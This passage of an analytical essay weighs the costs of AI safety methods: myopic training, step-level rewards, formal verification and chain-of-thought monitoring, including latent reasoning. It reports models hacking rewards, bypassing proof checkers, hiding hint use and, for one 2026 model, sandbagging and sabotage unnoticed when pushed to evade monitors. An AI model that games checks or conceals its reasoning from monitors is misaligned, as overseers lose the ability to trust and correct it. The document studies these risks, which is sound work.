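The first two columns come from results DeepMind released, which Heath checked but did not reproduce by training new systems. For the third, he trained two simple classifiers on examples from the grid. One predicted the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking, and he used the difference between the two probabilities as approval.

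The apparent large loss of performance is hard to interpret because the systems had so little training. Heath's best system trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. It was also the best of several configurations, most of which he ran only once. The absence of hacking is equally hard to interpret because, as Heath points out, a system that fails at almost everything will rarely manage to block a camera and push in two boxes. He calls the work a pilot and leaves open whether longer training would restore the missing performance, bring back the hacking, or both.

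Even in a successful version, the second classifier would have to learn from examples of hacking, so somebody would have to be able to recognise hacking. This is easy in a grid with one known trick, but MONA's main attraction is that it doesn't require the overseer to detect the trick.

### Rewarding steps or final answers

Process-based feedback also requires somebody to judge steps, and researchers have tested it far more widely than they have MONA. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, an early comparison of the two methods, Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that rewarding final answers was enough to keep the number of wrong answers low, and took fewer labels. But feedback on the steps, or an approximation of it, helped reduce errors in the reasoning. They recommended outcome-based feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success,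 and process-based feedback for most others.

Lightman and colleagues extended earlier work on step feedback in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They showed that such feedback could improve mathematical reasoning and released PRM800K, a large collection of step labels, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field. Developers can use such labels to train a process reward model, which then scores new steps automatically. Human experts had to judge each step in PRM800K, and *MM-PRM* (2025), a paper on mathematical problems with images, describes this kind of labelling as costly, slow and difficult to scale.

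The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps, while developing its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its 2025 report on the model lists them among the attempts that failed. The company found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. Automatic labels might not be good enough, and human labels would not scale. Learned step scores also led to reward hacking, and retraining the reward model to correct this took more resources and complicated training. DeepSeek concluded that process reward models were useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were limited compared with the extra computation.

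This is one of the few cases in which a leading developer tried step-level feedback and publicly explained why it stopped. But DeepSeek was using the method to improve performance, so dropping it was not a case of abandoning a safety restriction. DeepSeek also had no reason to consider any safety benefit when deciding whether to keep the method.

Later papers describe similar drawbacks. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that process reward models can be difficult to train and may need several passes through the model, or a search, while an outcome reward model needs one pass. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, attributes the popularity of outcome rewards to their low cost and reliability on tasks with clearly correct answers.

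Safety researchers recommend step feedback against reward hacking, while DeepSeek dropped it partly because it caused reward hacking, but the two groups are largely concerned with different tasks. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that an outcome reward is hard to hack if a trustworthy program checks the answer, whereas a learned step scorer can be biased and exploitable. In mathematics, then, adding a step scorer may make hacking worse. A contract review has no such checker, so its final score can also be exploited, and judging the steps may be safer.

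### When step rewards improve accuracy

Step rewards can also increase performance. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), Palandye, Glick and Kaul trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on school mathematics problems. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a reference solution, and the outcome reward depended only on the final answer. They also tried three mixtures of the two.

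| Weight on steps | Weight on final answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

With the same number of training steps, rewarding only the steps of a solution gave an accuracy ten percentage points higher than rewarding only the answer. This is probably because a small model often gets the whole problem wrong, and an outcome reward of zero doesn't indicate which steps were right. But the mixture with 10% on steps did worse than the outcome reward alone, so adding a little step feedback to ordinary training doesn't necessarily improve it.

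The extra labels were free in this experiment because a program could compare the model's steps with the worked solutions supplied with the problems. A developer training a model to review contracts would have to pay for such labels. The result also comes from one very small model and may not apply to larger models that succeed often enough to learn from final answers.

Step rewards alone gave higher accuracy than outcome rewards alone, but less valid reasoning. In a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the reasoning was logically valid with step rewards alone and 40% with outcome rewards alone, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that step rewards improved validity. The model tended to write long chains that repeated steps or digressed and returned, probably because each matching step could earn a reward. With 90% of the weight on steps and 10% on the answer, 60% of the reasoning was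 valid. An overseer who reads the reasoning might prefer that mixture, even though its accuracy was about three percentage points lower.

None of these rewards was myopic, because Palandye and colleagues combined the step scores into a single reward for the whole answer. The ordinary training runs in the MONA experiments also had step rewards, and the models still learned to hack.

### Step rewards calculated from outcomes

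To avoid paying human experts to judge each step, researchers often calculate step rewards from final answers. As *MM-PRM* explains, they take a partly finished solution, have a model complete it several times, and score the last step by the share of completions that succeed. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) uses this method as a baseline, with eight completions for each step. At that rate, labelling a ten-step solution takes 80 completions, which requires a lot of computation.

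Farquhar and colleagues rule out this kind of reward for MONA, because approval must not depend on the observed consequences of an action. Suppose a company uses it to score the contract reviewer's checklist. A model completes the review eight times from an easy checklist, and all eight reviews get high marks, so the checklist scores 1. An honest checklist scores only 0.625, because its hard questions expose mistakes in three of the eight reviews. Even if training optimizes only the immediate score, that score already includes the advantage that the easy checklist will bring later, so the system learns to write easy checklists, just as it would under ordinary training.

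Calculated step rewards do little harm when a program can reliably check the final answer, as in much of mathematics, but developers also have little need for MONA on those tasks. Where the final score can be misleading, a developer that wants MONA's protection can't use calculated rewards and has to get forecasts from people, or from models that judge each step without seeing how it turns out. A rival can train on the final score alone.

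## Measured costs of formal verification

Myopic training depends on someone's forecast of whether an action will turn out well. A formal proof needs no forecast, but the resources it requires depend on what the developer wants to prove. In the contract example, the company might want to prove something about the reviewing network itself, such as that small changes in wording never change its verdict. It might have the AI write a program that calculates the payments due, and want to prove that the program is correct. Or it might want to prove something about what happens after it signs, such as that it will never owe more than ten million dollars. Researchers have good figures for proofs about networks and programs, but only miniature examples of proofs about consequences.

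### Bounding a network's output

An image classifier gives each possible label a score and picks the highest. Attackers can often change its answer by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Failed attacks don't prove that a classifier is safe, because a better attack may exist. A certificate guarantees that no alteration up to a fixed size will change the answer.

The simplest way to bound a network's outputs is interval bound propagation, which replaces each input with a range and calculates each layer's range from the previous layer's. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) use it in their training method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*.

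Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.05. Two hidden units calculate

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

and the network answers correctly if m = h₁ + h₂ − 0.9 is positive. The smallest possible h₁ combines the smallest x₁ with the largest x₂, which gives 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30, and the largest is 0.50. Similarly, h₂ lies between 0.70 and 0.90. So m lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and no attack of this size can succeed.

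If the attacker can change each input by 0.1, the same calculation puts m between −0.1 and 0.7, and the certificate fails. The network is still safe, because both hidden units stay positive, so h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁ and m can't fall below 0.1. The calculation doesn't show this because it adds the smallest h₁, which occurs when x₂ is large, to the smallest h₂, which occurs when x₂ is small. In a deep network, this error accumulates from layer to layer.

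More thorough verifiers remove the slack by splitting the problem into cases, such as one where a hidden unit is zero and one where it is positive. Each uncertain unit can double the number of cases. Exact verification is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time.

### The price in accuracy

Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose. Ordinary training reduces the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are. Certified training also reduces the loss at the worst end of the calculated range. One leading method minimises

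αL_ver + (1 − α)L_adv

where L_ver is that worst-case loss, L_adv is the loss on the most damaging alteration a quick search can find, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Raising α generally makes the network easier to verify and less accurate on unaltered images. Oddly, training on tighter bounds gives worse results than training on loose intervals, apparently because the tighter bounds make the loss harder to minimise.

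The usual test is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give results for four networks trained with this method. The attacker may change each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, by at most 2 or 8. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier also proves that no permitted change to the image would change the label.

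| Largest change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Normal width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 | Normal width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Ordinary classifiers, many of them larger, have scored above 95% on CIFAR-10 for years. Compared with them, protection from the smaller alterations lowers accuracy by at least ten percentage points, and protection from the larger ones lowers it by almost forty. The guarantee covers only about two-thirds of the images for the smaller alterations and one-third for the larger ones. The figures for larger alterations somewhat overstate the loss, because other methods, which limit how fast a network's output can change, do better there. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls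 those methods the unquestioned state of the art for that test.

The wide network in the second row shows how the computing time needed for verification can lead to a loss of performance. It is more accurate than the narrower network but has a lower certified accuracy, partly because the verifier ran out of time on more than twice as many images. If every undecided image were safe, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%. A developer who has to show a certificate would still choose the narrower, less accurate network.

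Ladner and colleagues' figures cover six networks, including two trained on a harder image set. The verifier failed to decide 2,994 of 60,000 cases, and at 1,000 seconds each, those failures alone used about 830 hours. Much of this time may be unnecessary. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) cut the time limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 when they compared training methods on CIFAR-10. Total verification time fell from 1,311 hours to 208 for one leading method and from 1,585 to 227 for another, and the set of best networks stayed the same.

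Progress in reducing the loss of accuracy has been slow. For small alterations, a new technique in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* raised standard accuracy by 1.8 points and certified accuracy by 0.9, and the paper describes gains of this size as in line with the best in the field. For larger alterations, Kaulen and colleagues found that the oldest interval methods, when properly tuned, still compete with the newest. They also found that researchers commonly tune their methods on the same images they use to report results. Every method did worse when Kaulen's team tuned it on separate images, so published figures probably understate the loss of accuracy.

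These certificates also apply to one image at a time. A certified accuracy of 66% describes only the test images, so a company that wanted guarantees for customers' new images would have to run the verifier on each one. It would then pay for verification during use as well as during training.

### The largest networks

The competition behind these figures is held every year, and in 2026 its organisers ran thirteen verification tools on the same kinds of rented hardware. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (adjustable values). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for VGG-16 within a total limit of six hours. Some of those properties let an attacker change only one pixel, while others allowed changes to the whole image. The 2020 language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16.

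Besides their size, language models are difficult to verify because they are transformers, which use more complicated operations than older image classifiers do. The competition included two image transformers, which their designers had made shallow and narrow so that verification would be feasible. They had between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and labelled only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The overall winner proved 123 of the 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, proved all 200, but this result calls for some caution. The designers had removed most of the false properties from the test, so a tool that wrongly reported a proof would be hard to catch. On other tests, the organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers as incorrect or lacking a required counterexample.

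One test on language used filters that recognise certain kinds of message, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot. For each message, the test's designers produced many rewordings with the same meaning, used a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the results. The verifier had to prove that the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The best tools settled all 1,080 cases, but the filter gave the right answer throughout the box in only 418 of them. The filter had only about 4,000 parameters. The proof did not cover the language model that produced the numbers, so it gives no guarantee for a rewording that this model places outside the box.

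A developer today could certify a small filter attached to the contract reviewer, but not the reviewer itself. Adding the filter would barely affect the developer's ability to compete with an unrestricted rival. If every deployed network had to be certified, however, the developer could use only networks far too small to review contracts.

### What it cost to prove a kernel correct

Programs are easier to verify than neural networks because people write them in parts with a stated purpose. The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and decides which other programs may use it. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the proof that the kernel's code does what its specification requires.

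The seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof has about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of code. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Even without counting that reusable work, proving the kernel correct took five times as much labour as building it. The team estimated that a second kernel of the same kind would need about six person-years of proof.

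The verified seL4 kernel runs about as fast as comparable unverified kernels. In Hubinger's terms, verification made the product much more expensive to produce but barely affected its performance. The proof holds only if the hardware works and, in its original form, only if the compiler translates the C code correctly.

Few companies will formally verify software unless a failure would be disastrous, because a rival can write the same program with a fraction of the labour, release it, and repair the faults that customers report.

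### Programs that AI systems prove

AI systems can now write both a program and the proof that it meets its specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on thousands of such tasks, giving them only a formal specification. One task was to write code that adds two numbers written as strings of ones and zeros. The specification requires the result to be a valid string of the same kind, with a value equal to the sum of the two inputs' values. The model must also write enough of an argument for a proof checker to confirm that the code meets these requirements. If the checker rejects the attempt, the model sees the error messages and tries again, usually for up to five attempts in total.

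The researchers used the languages Dafny, Lean, and Verus (which verifies Rust programs). An automatic solver does most of the logical work in Dafny and Verus, while Lean usually needs a more explicit proof.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The models easily wrote plausible programs, and most of the difficulty was in proving them correct. A developer allowed to release only proven code would therefore have to withhold many programs that a rival could sell immediately. The number withheld also depends heavily on the programming language. With the best model, customers who want Rust would get less than half as many verified programs as customers who accept Dafny.

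The last column shows an advantage of verification. When several models attempt a task, a person doesn't have to decide which answer to trust, because the checker accepts only valid proofs. Running nine models instead of one raises the success rate in Dafny by almost fifteen percentage points and adds only computing time. Combining several models' answers is less safe for the contract reviewer's reports, because no program can pick out the correct report.

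These tasks are much smaller than seL4, and most have solutions of under 100 lines. The models succeeded less often as their programs became longer. They also did poorly on code for calculating with very large numbers, where the best model solved 26% of tasks in Dafny and 3% in Verus. The results give no reason to think that these models could have verified a whole kernel.

But progress has been fast. In an older test of 782 Dafny programs, the code is already written and the model only has to fill in the missing parts of the proof. The best model succeeded on 68% in June 2024 and on 89% a little over a year later. The number of programs left for people to finish by hand would have fallen from about 250 to about 85. All nine models have since been surpassed, so the labour needed today is probably even lower.

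AI is also making verification tools quicker to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, a verifier for neural networks, in two months by having Anthropic's Claude write the code. In the 2026 competition it came second of thirteen, with 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it. The winning tool builds on years of research by several university groups.

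Making proofs easier to produce doesn't guarantee that the specification is right. For example, if a specification requires only that a sorting program return a list in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. In roughly a quarter of the cases, the model had proved something other than what the task was meant to require. Some models also attempted to bypass verification, for example by inserting a command that makes the checker accept a statement without proof. Software can detect that command, but it can't detect a specification that doesn't match what people want.

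### Guarantees about the world

Dalrymple and colleagues propose guaranteed safe AI, which would use a specification, a world model and a verifier to extend proof from programs to their effects on the world. The work includes building the world model, which is mostly unnecessary for a proof about seL4 or a sorting program.

The 2026 competition included a very small case of this kind. A neural network controls a simulated quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft, and the verifier has to show that the controller keeps it stable from a given region of starting states. The best two tools settled all 80 problems, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to the other 12. But to make verification easier, the designers had replaced the equations of flight with a second small network that approximates them. The proofs apply to that approximation, and a real quadrotor could behave differently because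 of a gust of wind or any error in the second network.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about systems of symbols and apply to the physical world only as far as the model matches it. He thinks the most worrying threats from AI involve processes, such as those of human biology, that are far too complex to model in enough detail. Even with a good model, he argues, a proof would need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody could take. He also doubts that AI will make the modelling much easier before dangerous systems arrive.

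Supporters can reply that a world model need not be complete. Dalrymple and colleagues accept upper bounds on the probability of harm, so a model can leave out detail as long as the bounds allow for every effect that detail might have. An engineer doesn't need to predict each gust to show that a bridge will survive any wind below a certain speed. This answers the claim that guarantees need perfect models, which are impossible to build, but relying on bounds reduces performance. Suppose the company requires that the chance of owing more than ten million dollars on any contract be at most 1%. For one contract the true chance is 0.4%, but the world model is so rough that the company can only prove the chance is below 3%. The restricted system has to reject the contract, while a rival without the restriction can sign it and keep the profit.

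World models are harder to check than proofs, which weakens another reply, that AI could build the models as it now writes proofs. A short, trusted program can check a proof even from an untrustworthy source, but nobody has a program that checks whether a model of insolvency or disease is true. People would have to test the model against experience, and it might still fail in conditions that have never occurred. Nobody has a program that checks whether a specification is right, either. Even for short programs, about a quarter of the sampled specifications, many of them translated by language models, did not match their intended meaning, and stating what counts as harm to a society is much harder.

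Guarantees therefore look most affordable where engineers have reliable models and can state exactly what must not happen, as in flight control or a power grid. Companies in those fields often have to satisfy a regulator before they can sell anything, so an unverified rival has less of an advantage. For general-purpose assistants, engineers have neither reliable models of the assistants' surroundings nor an agreed specification, and the leading AI companies compete most directly over these products.

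### Training a model to pass

The inspections in Hubinger's proposals are a weaker kind of verification, and they become expensive if training rarely produces a model transparent enough to pass.

If each training run passes with probability p, and the runs are independent, a developer needs an average of 1/p runs to get one that passes, or four if p = 0.25. At that probability, there is a 32% chance that none of the first four passes, and a developer who wants to be 95% sure of success has to plan for eleven. If four runs mean four times the compute, the formula for leads from the earlier section gives a delay of about ten months when compute grows fivefold a year, and about six months when it grows fifteenfold. Both delays are longer than the four-month lead in that section.

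Checking early reduces the cost. Suppose developers inspect the model repeatedly and abandon a failing run, on average, after a fraction f of its training. The expected cost, in full runs, is then

1 + f(1/p − 1)

With f = 0.2 and p = 0.25, this comes to 1.6 runs instead of four. But the runs may not be independent. If a training method tends to produce models that nobody can understand, the next attempt will probably fail for the same reason, and the developer will have to change the method instead of trying again.

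Relaxed adversarial training is meant to raise p, the chance that a training run passes. Ordinary adversarial training looks for specific inputs that make a model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them, so it can't help with inputs that nobody finds. The relaxed version doesn't depend on finding them, because it trains the model to lower the overseer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, but the extra oversight makes each run more expensive. If the cost of a run rises by a factor of c and the chance of passing rises from p to q, the method saves money when c is less than q/p. For example, if runs cost 50% more but the pass rate triples from 25% to 75%, the expected cost of getting a pass falls from that of four ordinary runs to that of two.

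Certified training similarly trains an image classifier to pass the check it will later face. Its record suggests that this works but makes the network somewhat less accurate. A network can't cheat a check based on interval bounds, because the bounds are never too narrow, but an overseer's estimate can be wrong. Hubinger warns that a model trained to lower that estimate may learn to hide what it is doing. The pass rate would then rise and the developer's costs would fall without any gain in safety.

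A low pass rate is also dangerous when the check is fallible, because more of the models that pass are unsafe. Suppose the check passes every safe model and 5% of unsafe ones. If a quarter of training runs produce safe models, about 13% of the models that pass are unsafe. If only one run in twenty does, about 49% are, and a developer who keeps training until a model passes would pay for about ten runs on average.

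## Measured costs of keeping reasoning readable to an overseer

An inspector who can read a model's reasoning is less likely to pass an unsafe model. Readable reasoning also makes it easier to check a single answer. For example, if the lawyer checking the contract reviewer's claim about clause 40 could read the reviewer's reasoning, she could check it step by step instead of retracing every definition herself, and she might notice that the reviewer had skipped something. A developer who wants to offer this kind of oversight has to avoid methods that would make the model cheaper or more capable but leave its reasoning unreadable.

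### Why models write out their reasoning

Leading language models now write a chain of thought, often a very long one, before they answer or act. An AI monitor can read it and flag signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue that hard tasks force today's models to put some of their reasoning into words. Its roughly forty authors include Barnes, Hubinger, Lindner and Shah, and many worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

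The argument depends on how a transformer works. Information moves up through a stack of layers and can return from a later layer to an earlier one only through the text. Each word the model writes enters at the bottom of the stack when the model produces the next one, so the text serves as working memory. If a model has 100 layers and needs ten of them for each step of reasoning, it can take ten steps without writing anything, but reasoning with fifty dependent steps has to pass through the text.

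Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. This habit has helped researchers catch models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their reward, but Korbak and colleagues consider it less dependable than a model's need to write out its reasoning to complete a hard task. Even on hard tasks, models may write out only part of their reasoning, and that part may look harmless. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic test in which researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

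### How training can make reasoning harder to read

Training that rewards only the final answer gives a model no reason to disguise its reasoning or to keep it clear. Developers used to train models almost entirely on text that people had written or rated. Reinforcement learning on results has no such connection to human language, and Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained this way drifted away from legible English. If developers also reward short reasoning to save computation, the model may learn to leave out steps that an overseer needs.

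Rewarding a model for reasoning that passes a monitor can teach it to conceal what the monitor looks for. Training answers to look good may also change the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that reasoning can become harder to monitor when rewards don't match the designer's intentions.

Safety methods can therefore conflict. Process-based feedback on the chain of thought puts optimization pressure on the text that the monitor reads. A developer who leaves the reasoning ungraded gives up whatever step rewards would have added, which was ten percentage points of accuracy in Palandye and colleagues' experiment with a very small model. Korbak and colleagues accept, however, that a large improvement in alignment might justify a small loss of monitorability.

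### Prover–verifier games

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how training a model to write solutions that others can check affects its accuracy. The researchers, at OpenAI, used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems.

OpenAI first trained a model only to get the right answer. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They judged solutions reliably before this training, but became slower and less accurate as it went on, especially on problems that the model often got wrong. OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

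The alternative is a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier, which scores how likely each one is to be correct. The researchers tell the prover either to be helpful, by writing correct solutions that convince the verifier, or to be sneaky, by writing convincing wrong ones. In each round they train the verifier on solutions from earlier provers, then train a prover against the new verifier. Ideally, the helpful prover's solutions would all be correct and accepted, and the verifier would reject every wrong solution that a sneaky prover of the same kind could write, but real models don't meet either condition perfectly.

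The most successful reward starts from V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's attempts at that problem. If V′ is positive, the helpful prover earns V′ for a correct solution and −V′ for a wrong one. If V′ is zero or negative, the prover earns −1 whether or not the solution is correct. The scores in this example are invented:

| Helpful prover's solution | Verifier's score | V′ | Reward |
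|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |

A correct solution that the verifier scores low earns less reward than a wrong solution that it scores fairly high. This could easily lower accuracy somewhat. But when the researchers tried a reward that put correctness first, the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool.

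After several rounds, contractors could check the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could check the untrained model's, and the prover had become much more accurate. It still got fewer answers right than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax and show it in charts, but they don't give a number for it.

The method also takes more training. Each round starts again from the original models and keeps only the solutions collected so far. If a round takes as long as an ordinary run of reinforcement learning, five rounds take about five times as much training. The verifier adds little compute, since it worked well with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover led to high accuracy, but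 the solutions were hard to read. The researchers had not tuned every setting, so they can't rule out that better settings would help.

Kirchner and colleagues warn that they may have overstated the tax, because they used the same text as both the model's working and its explanation. Instead, one model could reason without having to be readable, and another could turn the result into something people can check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* develops this idea by training a solver for correctness and then a separate "translator".

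A translator might recover much of the lost accuracy, but the developer then has to run two models for every answer. The overseer also learns less, because a translated solution can show that an answer is right without revealing how the solver reached it. The lawyer could confirm that clause 40 is harmless, but she would not learn that the reviewer had found a problem in clause 41 and left it out. Both versions of the game also need training problems with known answers, which are plentiful in school mathematics but scarce in contract review.

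### The monitorability tax

Monitors are meant to catch misbehaviour as well as mistakes, so OpenAI later measured more than whether people can check a solution. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. OpenAI built 13 evaluations. Some changed the agent's situation, for example by adding a hint, and tested whether the monitor could tell why the agent's behaviour had changed. In others, the monitor had to work out which of a few possible methods the agent had used, or whether it had hacked its reward.

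In almost every setting, monitoring the chain of thought worked much better than monitoring only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. The researchers also found no meaningful loss of monitorability over two of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs at the time, but they warned that much larger runs might cause one.

To study the effect of model size, researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100. They trained all of them with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, then compared models of equal capability. A larger model does more computation for each word, so more of its reasoning can stay out of the text. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger one that reasoned only briefly, and was easier to monitor.

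OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for the extra computation needed to match a larger model's capability with a smaller model whose reasoning is easier to monitor. The term also covers the slightly lower capability that a developer gets if it spends the same computation on the smaller model. A developer can therefore choose whether its customers notice a higher running cost or lower performance.

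The post does not put figures on either, so the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose the large model costs ten units per token and answers a question with 1,000 tokens. The small model costs one unit per token and needs 25,000 tokens to do equally well. If c is the cost per token and n the number of tokens, the tax is

(c_small × n_small) / (c_large × n_large) = 25,000 / 10,000 = 2.5

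The small model would cost no more if it needed only 10,000 tokens. A monitor widens the gap because it has to read every token. At 0.2 units per token read, the easily monitored answer costs 30,000 units in total, almost three times the other answer's 10,200.

Customers would also wait longer, which OpenAI left out of its comparison. Even if the small model writes four times as fast as the larger one, it takes more than six times as long to answer, so a ten-second answer would take about a minute. A developer could limit the delay and extra computation by using the small model only where a failure would be serious. If it did so for one answer in ten, total computation, excluding monitoring, would rise by 15%.

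A developer can make this trade only where a smaller model can match a larger one. On the hardest tasks, a competing developer would run its largest model for as long as it could afford, and there might be no smaller model that could match it. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and one was noticeably out of line with the others. The capability tests covered mathematics, science and programming, so the tax could differ for other work.

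Questioning a model afterwards may cost a developer less, because it would be needed only when something looked suspicious. The researchers asked models whether they had relied on a hint, or done "something sketchy", and let the monitor read the reasoning that followed. This improved monitorability, mostly because of the new reasoning rather than the model's answer. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

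### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Both taxes assume that the model still reasons in text. A rival could save much more by moving the reasoning out of the text altogether. At each step, a language model produces a long list of numbers, called a vector, and uses it to choose the next token. Only the token goes back to the first layer. Latent reasoning feeds the vector back instead. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes the process with two equations, which in simplified form are

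hₜ = F(x, e₁, …, eₜ) and eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

where x is the question, F is the model and hₜ is the vector it produces at step t. The function g either leaves the vector as it is or applies a learned adjustment, and the result eₜ₊₁ becomes part of the next input. After a set number of steps, the model writes its answer in ordinary text.

Coconut and CODI are two methods for training such a model. Coconut starts with written reasoning and gradually replaces more of it with vectors during training. CODI trains the model to compress its own written reasoning into vectors.

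The main attraction of latent reasoning is that it takes less computation. *Thinking in Latents* (2026) cites the overhead of long written reasoning as its motivation, and *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that existing methods typically use only around ten latent tokens. If a model would otherwise write 500 tokens of reasoning and a 50-token answer, replacing the reasoning with ten latent tokens would reduce the total from 550 tokens to 60. That is about a ninth of the computation if every token takes the same amount.

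Latent reasoning can also improve performance. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a vector of 4,000 sixteen-bit numbers can hold up to 64,000 bits. A model that doesn't have to settle on one word can keep several possibilities open. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites evidence that latent reasoning can beat written reasoning on tasks that reward backtracking or exploring many options at once. On those tasks, requiring readable text could raise a developer's costs and worsen results.

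Some researchers are looking for a compromise in hybrid methods, which alternate between text and vectors so that an overseer can read part of the reasoning. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) suggests that models can get the same savings while reasoning in discrete tokens, although these abstract tokens need not mean anything to a human reader.

A looped transformer is a less drastic change. It passes information through the same layers several times before producing each word. If the 100-layer model from the earlier example went through its layers three times, it could take thirty steps between words instead of ten. It would still write a chain of thought, but fewer tasks would require one.

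### Less readable reasoning in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Fortune (2026) covered reports that it uses a looped transformer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and includes incriminating information less often. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that it hides messages in ordinary-looking text. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

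The UK's AI Security Institute tested how much Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model the institute had tested before got beyond problems of about six minutes. Models still have to reason in text on longer problems, but overseers can now rely on this for far fewer tasks. The institute's own report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than expected.

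Models' control over their chain of thought has also increased quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI published tests in which models had to follow instructions about their reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. By September, the rate was 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra, according to the trade publication Forkast. The March and September tests may differ, so only the Sol and Astra rates can be safely compared.

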